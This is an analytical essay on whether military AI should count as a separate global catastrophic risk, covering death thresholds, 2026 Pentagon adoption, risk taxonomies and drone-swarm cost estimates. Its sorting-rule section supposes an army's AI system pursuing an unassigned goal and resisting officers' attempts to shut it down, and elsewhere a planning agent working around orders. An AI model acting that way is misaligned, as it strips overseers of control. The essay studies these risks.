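# Military AI as a Global Catastrophic Risk: How It Is Defined, Estimated and Ranked

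## What military AI is and what counts as a global catastrophe

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling spare parts to choosing targets. Researchers who study threats to humanity, and foundations that fund work to reduce them, keep lists of threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. The question is whether military AI should be a separate entry on these lists.

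Publications differ on whether to treat military AI as a global catastrophic risk of its own. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on the gravest dangers to humanity, does so in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, where Garcia (2026) covers AI in military decision-making as the fourth risk in the volume. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, instead called it a "contributor", and saw much more catastrophic potential in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons than in autonomous weapons alone. They also found that researchers in the field had mostly worried about future AI with human-level ability in all areas, usually imagined outside the military, and had paid little attention to what armed forces were doing with the systems they already had.

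Listing military AI as a separate risk can attract grants and specialists dedicated to it. If funders instead treat it as part of nuclear risk or the general problem of AI safety, they are relying on people in those fields to work on it.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life across several regions of the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A nuclear war that killed 300 million people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Readers can easily confuse the two terms when reading about military AI, but evidence that a technology could help to kill millions does not show that it could end humanity.

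Researchers have not agreed on how large a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues quote an influential early answer from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths, such as a major earthquake or an act of nuclear terrorism, might not qualify. One with 10 million deaths, a thousand times as many, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would qualify even if some region of the world escaped unharmed.

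Maas and colleagues set their own threshold within this gap. They count an event, or a chain of directly connected events, as a global catastrophe if it kills a million or more people in several regions of the world over a period of a few minutes to several years. They concede that any threshold is contestable. The choice hardly matters for many of the risks the field studies, because the scenarios involve hundreds of millions of deaths and would exceed any of the thresholds. It matters more for weapons, because a plausible war might kill several hundred thousand people, or two or three million, and whether it counts would depend on the threshold.

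However many people an event kills, it must also meet the definition's other conditions. A government's use of autonomous weapons to kill two million people inside its own borders would be among the worst crimes in history, but it would fall outside the definition because it happened in one region. A series of unconnected small wars, each somewhat deadlier because drones had become cheap, could kill more than a million people over thirty years and also fall outside. A nuclear exchange followed by famine in distant countries would fall inside if the famine counts as directly connected to the war, which seems right.

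A cyber attack that cost the world 10 trillion dollars but killed few people would count as a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's economic test, but not under a test based on deaths. Two estimates of the risk from military AI are directly comparable only if they use the same threshold, because the chance of a war that kills a million people is at least as high as the chance of one that kills ten million, and may be much higher.

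### What armed forces use AI for

An early success for military AI came in logistics. In the Gulf War of 1991, the US military planned transport and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that this one application had repaid thirty years of investment in AI, but DARPA was not a neutral judge, since it had made much of that investment. Armed forces now also use AI to forecast when equipment will need maintenance.

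Militaries use AI in intelligence work because sensors collect far more data than analysts can examine. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, traces the American effort to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with Google as a partner. Maven used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to recognise and classify possible targets in surveillance data. The software company Palantir later took over the project, and NATO has adopted Maven's successor. Ukraine has used another Palantir product to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The combined data showed Russian positions and guided long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson.

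Targeting grows out of the same work. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to propose targets. The Belfer Center group describes them as highly precise tools. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, emphasizes speed instead. It writes in *What happens when war gets automated?* that AI let the Israeli military find and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. Evidence for one claim does not support the other. If an army finds targets a hundred times faster and its error rate stays the same, its mistakes also increase a hundredfold over the same period.

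In cyber operations, defenders and attackers can use the same software to find weaknesses in a network, whether to repair them or to break in. Planners also use AI for wargames. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek generate military simulations on its own.

AI could be used around nuclear forces for early warning, intelligence analysis and missile defence. These uses would affect nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that states use to detect an attack and to order or prevent nuclear use. Experts were already discussing AI for nuclear command and control during the Cold War. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of it is in service today because, as Garcia notes, states guard their military AI closely.

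Autonomous weapons are the best-known use of military AI and in some ways the oldest. During the Second World War, navies fired torpedoes that homed in on the sound of a ship. Dozens of countries have for years protected their warships with automatic cannons that shoot down incoming missiles, because a human gunner would be too slow.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions, but a human formally decides. For example, software might search drone footage and mark a building as an enemy command post. If an officer reads the recommendation and orders a strike, the software is decision support. If the same software is inside a drone that then attacks the building without further human action, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

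A person who formally makes a decision may still defer to a machine. Garcia warns that commanders may act on a machine's recommendation when they would once have waited for a detailed analysis. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. An officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds apiece has made those decisions, but perhaps only in a legal sense.

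Autonomy also doesn't track danger very well. The homing torpedoes of the 1940s steered themselves to their targets, but the most one could do was sink a ship. An AI model that drafts options for a head of government in a crisis doesn't fire weapons, yet it could affect whether a war starts. Diplomats have still concentrated on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. How the laws of war apply to decision-support systems remains an open question. Some legislators do consider both. In a June letter about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what capacity for preventing civilian harm covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and "AI-enabled decision support systems".

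### How far adoption has gone in 2026

Several countries now use AI decision-support systems in active operations. Three years ago, Maas and colleagues cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that most military uses of AI were in their infancy and that most would arise in logistics and training, away from the battlefield. That may still be true by number of users, but it no longer describes the front line. China made the "intelligentisation" of its forces official policy in 2020, as part of a modernisation it aims to complete by 2035.

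The United States has made the most explicit commitment. In a strategy memo signed on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), ordered the Pentagon's leadership to create an "AI-first" force and carry out seven leading projects (Department of War, 2026). One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Swarm Forge, is to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The department's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists the same seven projects.

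Several of the less prominent orders bear more directly on risk. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot forbid particular military applications. According to Founders Pledge, a dispute this year between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, centred on one such restriction, the company's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop.

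A memo shows what a minister has ordered, not what units have in service. The most visible result so far is GenAI.mil, a fairly ordinary platform that offers chatbots such as Google's Gemini to a workforce of about three million. It comes with free training, and the Department of War has certified its tools for sensitive but unclassified information.

The second much-reported step of 2026 was an order to create a regional unit. According to the official release, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the order came from the commander of U.S. Southern Command, the regional headquarters for the Caribbean, Central America and South America. The unit was to work with allies in that region against drug cartels and to help after natural disasters, but it did not yet have the staff or equipment to begin. Founders Pledge read too much into the news in April of "the U.S. military's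 new Autonomous Warfare Command" when it took it as a sign that small autonomous killer drones had become a permanent part of war.

The confusion is understandable. About a week later, Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce an autonomous warfare command. When DefenseScoop (2026) asked whether this meant Southern Command's unit or a different one, an official only referred back to the testimony. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a military-wide Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the top tier of its operational headquarters (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command still needs legislation, and its target date is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A small team is to prepare for it until then.

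The budget is a firmer sign of direction. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That is roughly 240 times as much. Defences against drones bring the total request to about $74 billion. Congress decides how much to grant.

It also shows how unreliable the spending figures are. The Belfer Center group cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI will reach $38.8 billion in 2028, which is less than this one American request for the year before. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. The trade outlet MeriTalk describes the $54 billion as money for autonomous and remotely operated systems in the air, on land and at sea, so much of it would presumably buy aircraft, boats and vehicles, some of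 them controlled by humans.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Rapid adoption does not by itself make military AI a priority. Funders who compare causes commonly judge them on scale, tractability and neglectedness.

Scale is the size of the possible harm, weighted by its probability. A 1 in 100 chance of 10 million deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths both come to 100,000 expected deaths, so an unlikely danger can rank as high in scale as a likelier, smaller one. Someone who cares most about humanity's long-term future would still worry more about the larger one. Tractability is how much a given effort would reduce the risk, so a grant is poorly spent on a danger that nobody can lessen, however terrible.

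Neglectedness is how little effort a risk already receives relative to its size. It matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements. For military AI, the relevant effort is work to make the systems safer or to keep a crisis between their owners from escalating. The billions the Pentagon spends on military AI don't count, because they pay for building the systems and may add to the danger. Some risk-reduction work is cheap, such as the unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts that Founders Pledge funds, whose expense it describes as "coffee, crullers, and conference rooms".

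All three judgements depend on which dangers are meant. Misalignment risk is the risk that a capable AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, such as a military planning agent that works around its orders. Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system that fails or behaves unexpectedly in use, such as a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working system to do harm, as when a regime turns drones on its own citizens. AI could also make war more likely by changing what rival states stand to gain from striking first, even if every system works as designed and nobody misuses one. Researchers call this structural risk. Hegseth's memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

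## Deciding which risks belong to the category

Estimates of the risk from military AI depend partly on how analysts classify it. If an AI system misreads a troop movement and the resulting war ends in a nuclear exchange, an analyst could count the deaths under AI accidents, nuclear war or military AI. The many published schemes for classifying AI risks put war in different categories.

### Where the main taxonomies put war

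In the 2010s, analysts mostly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the machine that failed or the person who abused it. They wanted analysts to look also at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped to start and widen the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Whatever the railways contributed was neither an accident nor misuse, because the trains ran as designed and nobody abused them.

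The main example for AI involves nuclear weapons. States deter attack with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. If a rival used AI to find hidden missiles and submarines in sensor data, even a state that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI-controlled weapons.

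What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Armed forces face similar competitive pressure, and no authority above states can impose a safety standard on all of them.

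*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues that structure is better understood as a perspective on any risk than as a third category beside accidents and misuse. If so, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, since the Uber crash was both an accident and a product of bad incentives. The post also separates AI risks with structural causes from "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has exposed one side's missiles.

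*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AIs. War falls mostly under the AI race, the category for competitive pressure, which covers autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated defences retaliate against each other faster than humans can intervene. In a hypothetical example, military leaders might estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of weaponised superhuman AI, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war without it. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10 percent risk, although everyone else on Earth would bear it too.

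Two taxonomies from 2025 divide the subject differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. They put autonomous weapons under misuse, beside bioweapons, and treat race dynamics as an "amplifier" that worsens every risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares six catastrophic risks and mentions autonomous weapons as related to cyber attacks. Chin classes war between states separately, as a "geopolitical risk" that arises when countries race to develop AI, and concludes that the remedies for it depend more on how governments manage their relations than on how AI is developed.

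An earlier review of the academic literature, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), has one entry for "Security", which includes cyber warfare and arms races, and another for "Warfare", which covers AI amplifying the effects or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Across all four works, parts of military AI appear under at least seven headings. Splitting the subject up this way isn't exactly a mistake. Grey and Segerie sort by cause to find places to intervene, and they acknowledge that most real risks will combine several causes.

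Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorted disasters by how they unfold. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken markets, institutions and public trust until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. War could fit either description. A nuclear exchange is abrupt, while years of AI-assisted cyber attacks and regional wars could leave societies too weak to survive a later shock. Both types are existential, so the distinction doesn't help classify a war that kills five million people but from which the world recovers.

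The most official survey of AI risk leaves war out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They cover eight risks in three groups:

- malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliability and loss of control
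- systemic risks: effects on labour markets and on human autonomy

The 2026 edition has no section on military use, although its section on cyberattacks touches on it, since some of the attackers have links to states. The first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also left military applications such as autonomous weapons to other forums. It associated them with narrow AI, which performs one kind of task, whereas its subject was general-purpose AI. That reasoning is weaker now that the Pentagon offers general-purpose chatbots to about three million people and has ordered AI agents for battle management. The gap in the 2026 edition reflects a division of labour between institutions, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding that the military risk is small.

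### Risk factors and great-power war

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "risk". Kasirzadeh notes that people use it for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and the expected loss. Lists of global threats mix events with causes. Nuclear war is an event, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation's entry, "AI in military decision-making", is a cause that might lead to nuclear war, among other things.

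As *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* lists sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI. Ord also introduces the term "risk factor" for something that may not be an existential risk itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one.

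The usual example of a risk factor is great-power war. A war between the United States and China would probably not end humanity by itself. But it could push both countries to use nuclear weapons or spend heavily on new and more dangerous ones, and it would presumably end any cooperation between them on pandemics or AI safety. It is hard to dispute that great-power war is a risk factor, but how much it raises the risk is much less certain. War might also cause an existential catastrophe directly. *Great power conflict*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, gives a rough guess of 0.05% to 2% for the chance of this happening within a hundred years.

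Military AI would be a less direct cause of catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes it as something that could increase the risk factors for great-power war, nuclear instability and failures of AI safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can contribute to risk in this way without human-level intelligence. Even the belief that there is an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions and international coordination, and make fighting between the rivals more likely.

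Anyone who ranks global catastrophes as well as existential ones needs to adjust Ord's vocabulary. A great-power war that killed 20 million people and left civilisation standing would be only a risk factor on Ord's scale, but it would count as a global catastrophe under a threshold of one million or ten million deaths. Military AI is a risk factor on both scales, though fewer steps separate it from a global catastrophe than from an existential one.

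### The case for a separate category

Much AI safety work assumes that developers want to prevent harm. A state that builds military AI intends harm, at least to its enemies, and making a targeting system do exactly what its operators want makes it deadlier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes safety frameworks, which keep AI systems in line with human values, from arms control, which limits the military systems that states develop and deploy. The usual remedies for misuse, such as companies screening customers and courts punishing offenders, also don't work as well when the customer is the government that makes the laws.

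This argument covers fewer scenarios than it seems to. A state that orders an air strike intends the deaths it causes, but much of the worry about military AI concerns nuclear wars that begin with a misunderstanding, which hardly any state would intend.

Rivalry is another reason. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Officials on both sides can sincerely hold that view and still end up with the weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues put the race between companies in the same category as the military one, but companies, unlike states, have a national regulator that can restrain them.

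Military AI also doesn't depend on future breakthroughs. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) calls it a fixture of modern conflict and points to the drones and ground robots that have given Ukraine a tactical advantage against Russia. Researchers who look mainly for superintelligence could overlook it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers and military ethicists have both underestimated the catastrophic risk from AI agents that armed forces might build for cyber attacks, even though these two groups are best placed to study it. The war in Ukraine shows that today's AI is good enough to fight with, but whether it is good enough to help cause a global catastrophe depends on what it is connected to.

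Different institutions also handle the remedies. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, governments discuss autonomous weapons in a group of experts under a weapons convention in Geneva, and military AI more broadly at the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits. AI companies' safety teams don't negotiate in these forums. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that the Geneva group has met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement, and that states have no shared framework for assessing the dangers of military AI. People who want to change this need to know about verification and diplomacy, and could do useful work without training models.

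The point about institutions seems the strongest of the four, but it is a better argument for a separate programme of work, with its own staff and budget, than for a separate estimate of deaths.

### The case against a separate category

The main objection to a separate entry for military AI is that it counts the same deaths twice. If Maas and colleagues are right that AI is far more dangerous around nuclear forces than in autonomous weapons, most deaths in a military AI catastrophe would come from nuclear war. Many of the others would occur because humans lost control of a very capable system. Most lists of global risks already have entries for both nuclear war and loss of control over AI.

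An analyst who lists military AI as a separate risk can count the same deaths twice. In a hypothetical list, nuclear war accounts for 10 million expected deaths over the next century and misaligned AI for 20 million. Military AI plays a part in 3 million of the nuclear deaths and 2 million of the misalignment deaths. If the analyst adds a military AI entry of 5 million, the total rises to 35 million, although the expected deaths are still 30 million. A funder who relied on this list could credit one grant with saving the same lives twice.

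The boundary of the category is also hard to draw. SIPRI (2025) found that advances in civilian AI affect international security too, because people can misuse civilian systems for cyber attacks and weapons development, and because the open release of capable models could change how countries compete in military technology. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, treats military capability as something an AI system might seek as a step towards other goals, even if nobody built the system for an army.

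The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't cover every case. A conventional war between great powers, a massacre by autonomous weapons across several countries, or a military cyber attack that shut down power and water in several regions might kill millions without a nuclear weapon or a misaligned system. An analyst can count these deaths under military AI and leave the others in their existing categories, noting how much military AI increases them. The number counted under military AI then depends on whether such weapons and attacks could kill on that scale.

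The objection doesn't rule out a separate programme of work either. 80,000 Hours sees promise in people who understand both international conflict and another major problem, such as the risks from advanced AI. A funder can support these people without counting deaths from military AI separately.

### A rule for sorting scenarios

Most of a practical rule can come from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who point out that each way of looking at a risk implies a different change that would have prevented the harm. If the problem is misuse, someone should have changed a malicious person's motives or access. If it is an accident, an engineer should have been more careful or more competent. If it is structural, changing one person's behaviour would have left the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

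A scenario belongs to the field that could have prevented it. To find that field, an analyst can write out the scenario as far as the deaths, then replace the military AI with older software or with people doing the same job. If the deaths still happen, military AI did not cause them. Otherwise, the analyst lists the realistic changes that would have prevented them, including agreements between states, and notes who could have made each one. When several fields qualify, as they often will, the analyst counts the deaths once, under the event that killed people, and attributes to military AI only the difference it made to that event's probability.

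The first of four invented cases is a false radar alarm. A country uses AI to combine data from its early-warning radars. The system mistakes satellite debris for a missile attack and reports high confidence, and the president, who has six minutes to decide, orders a launch. Better testing of the software would have prevented the war, but so would a policy of never launching on a warning alone. The deaths therefore belong under nuclear war, with military AI as a risk factor. If the yearly chance of such a war was 1.0 in 1,000 with the older software and is 1.5 in 1,000 with the new system, military AI accounts for the additional 0.5 in 1,000. If the new system makes fewer mistakes than the old one, its contribution is negative.

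In the second case, a government fears that a rival's AI project will soon give the rival a decisive advantage, so it bombs the project's data centres. The rival retaliates and the war spreads. Replacing the military AI would change nothing, because the attackers used ordinary aircraft and the project may have been entirely civilian. Making the rival's system safer might not have helped either, since the attackers feared a well-behaved system that obeyed the rival. A verified agreement on what each side could build might have prevented the attack. This is conflict-driven risk, the risk that AI makes war between states more likely, faster or more destructive, and it matches Chin's geopolitical risk. It falls outside military AI if that term means AI that armed forces use.

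The third case is harder to classify. An army puts an AI system in charge of missiles and drones, and the system pursues a goal nobody gave it and resists when officers try to shut it down. Better alignment would have prevented the disaster, and so would a decision not to hand over the weapons. The right category depends on how capable the system is. If it could have obtained weapons on its own, or found another way to kill people, it would have been dangerous in a bank or a laboratory too, so the case belongs under misalignment. If it could do great harm only because an army had armed it, a military rule against doing so would have been enough to prevent the disaster, so the case belongs under both misalignment and military AI, with the deaths counted only once.

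In the last case, terrorists buy commercial drones, install freely available software that recognises people, and attack crowds in three cities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that cheap automated weapons could serve both armies and terrorist groups. This attack counts as misuse, though, because no army took part and changing what armies do would not have stopped it. Policing or controls on the software and explosives might have. The classification would change if the terrorists had stolen the drones from a badly guarded military depot. Either way, an attack that killed several thousand people would fall far below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

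The rule's weakness is that it depends on judging which changes were realistic, and people disagree about that. Someone who thinks nuclear states will never give up launching on warning will see the false alarm as mainly a software problem, while someone who thinks armies will adopt AI whatever anyone says will see it as mainly a nuclear policy problem. The rule at least makes that disagreement explicit, so people can consider evidence about what governments have agreed to in the past.

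### Common errors

People often mistakenly treat all nuclear risk as AI risk. Nuclear war was possible for decades before any army used modern AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983, and they suggest that an AI in control could have started a war. But the malfunction that produced the warning had nothing to do with AI. An estimate of the total chance of nuclear war therefore doesn't measure the danger from military AI. In the radar example, confusing the two would overstate AI's contribution by a factor of three.

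Equating military AI with "killer robots" may leave out most of the category. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports that most public and academic debate about military AI has concerned lethal autonomous weapons and the morality of letting machines decide who dies. According to SIPRI, diplomats have also discussed AI for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis since 2023, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision-support systems in 2025.

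Equating military AI with autonomous weapons misleads people. Someone who learns that drone swarms are unlikely to kill a million people may conclude that military AI poses no catastrophic risk, although a false radar alarm could lead to catastrophe without any robot. Someone who fears military AI may put all their effort into a ban on autonomous weapons, which would not cover software that advises a president during a missile alert.

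## Checking what could kill on a global scale: drone swarms and nuclear war

Writers on military AI have mostly discussed two ways it could reach the thresholds of one million or ten million deaths: an attack by swarms of small autonomous drones, and a nuclear war that AI helps cause.

### What a swarm would cost

The best-known estimate for swarms comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. He estimated the cost per death of an attack with "slaughterbots", very small drones that each find and kill one person. The institute made the name famous with a fictional film in 2017. Aguirre thought factories could soon make these drones for about $100 each. If half fail, each death takes two drones, or $200, and doubling that to allow for delivery gives $400.

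Aguirre calculated that causing 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. At the same rate, a million deaths would cost $400 million and ten million $4 billion.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of what it costs to kill with drones. Founders Pledge reported this year that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. At that rate, a million deaths would cost $1 billion and ten million would cost $10 billion. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has given similar figures. He told The Economist that each kill costs $878 in matériel (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*), and in June he told Reuters that the average over the past year was about $918 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian*). TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones*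 puts the cost in 2024 at about $1,650. Extending the trend to 2030 gives $270 to $400, though the newsletter calls that an aggressive scenario because Russia will keep adapting.

Brovdi's figures are hard to reconcile with how many drones Ukraine makes. Charter 97's *How Much Does It Cost Ukraine To Eliminate A Single Russian Occupier?* (2026) reports his count that drones killed more than 50,900 Russian soldiers in the first five months of 2026. At $918 per soldier killed, that comes to about $47 million. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives $500 as the price of a typical attack drone, so $47 million would buy about 93,000 drones for the five months, while Ukraine was making more than 800,000 a month.

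A cruder estimate uses national totals. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Ukraine would have built about 8 million drones in that time, or roughly 27 per casualty. At $500 each, that is about $14,000 per soldier killed or wounded, and more per death. This overstates the cost of killing, since many drones scout, hit vehicles or sit in storage. Brovdi's units may also be much better than average, but he has an interest in making them look good, and a figure for matériel leaves out the cost of pilots.

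| Deaths | At $400 each (Aguirre) | At $1,000 each (Founders Pledge) | At $14,000 each (Ukraine's total output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $40 million | $100 million | $1.4 billion |
| 1 million | $400 million | $1 billion | $14 billion |
| 10 million | $4 billion | $10 billion | $140 billion |

The Pentagon's $54 billion request for autonomous warfare would cover every sum in the table except the last. Several governments could already afford to cause a global catastrophe if price were the only obstacle.

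### Range, defences and cheaper weapons

Aguirre doubled the price to allow for delivery, which is probably the weakest step in the calculation. A sceptical reader commenting on the Future of Life Institute's post pointed out that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres. Consumer models that can fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A swarm released from one shipping container would need perhaps half an hour to spread over a radius of ten kilometres, and by then the noise and the news would have sent people indoors. Releasing drones from many places at once would help the attacker but make the operation harder to coordinate and hide.

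Killing large numbers of people with long-range drones would be expensive. According to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, Russia's Shahed attack drones can fly 2,000 kilometres and cost about $35,000 each, and fewer than 10 percent hit their target. Each hit therefore costs at least $350,000. Even if every hit killed ten people, a million deaths would cost $35 billion or more.

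Choussat thinks attackers could overcome small drones' limited range by using a larger aircraft or a missile to carry hundreds or even tens of thousands of them to a city. Drones that found nobody could land and wait, which uses far less energy than hovering, and so keep streets and buildings dangerous for days or weeks. Many people would then die because they could not reach food or medical care. If this is right, counting one death for every successful drone understates how many people a swarm could kill. However, nobody has mounted such an attack, and Choussat's scenario depends on cheap drones finding their way through buildings unaided.

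Defenders would also adapt. Radio jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, but it works by cutting a drone's link to a pilot or a satellite, and a fully autonomous drone needs neither. Defenders would still have nets, interceptor drones and electromagnetic weapons, which Choussat argues can protect a particular site but not a whole city. The sceptical reader replied to a similar argument from the institute that anyone who imagines better drones should imagine better defences too. The war in Ukraine gives both views some support, since three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets but drones still cause most of the casualties.

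To kill millions, a swarm would also have to work in many places. A million victims would mean killing nearly everyone in several large cities or attacking dozens, and people elsewhere would take shelter once they heard of the first attacks. According to Choussat, one advantage of drone swarms over biological weapons is that an attacker could besiege one city without the effects spreading. This might make swarms more tempting to use, but it also makes a global catastrophe less likely.

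Governments that want to threaten millions of people already have cheaper means than drones. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads. The Future of Life Institute estimates that one 100-kiloton warhead on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. Three such strikes would cost about $80 per death, a fifth of Aguirre's price for drones, although this leaves out the enormous cost of developing the weapons. A 1969 United Nations study put the cost of causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological ones. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that these prices are long out of date.

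A government without nuclear weapons can buy motors, batteries and cameras more easily than enriched uranium, so Choussat expects small and isolated states to want swarms more than the great powers do. Terrorists are a less plausible source of a global catastrophe, because an order for hundreds of thousands of armed drones would be hard to hide.

### Turchin's conditions and a failed forecast

Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, began with a simple model in which one drone kills one person and nobody defends themselves. With a future population of ten billion and drones at $30 each, killing everyone would cost $300 billion before delivery. Turchin assumed that no superpower would pay more than $100 billion for such a weapon, which implies a price of $10 per drone. From this and from the common objections to the idea, he derived the conditions under which swarms would become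 a global risk:

- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They can travel more than a thousand kilometres, possibly on larger carrier drones.
- Defences lag behind, so that swarms can find or make gaps in them.
- States build huge swarms as strategic weapons that can be turned on civilians, most likely during an arms race or a world war. A cyber attack or a mistaken command might then set them off.
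- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, arrives at least several years after drones become this good.

The last condition differs from the others because early superintelligence would leave drones just as deadly but pose a greater danger itself. Today's $500 attack drones are far too expensive to meet the condition on price. But Turchin's threshold is for killing everyone, and a swarm that killed one person in a thousand would kill more than a million people at a much higher price per drone.

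In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, mainly because states had other weapons that served the same purpose at least as cheaply and because industry could not make enough drones. They based the second reason on a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

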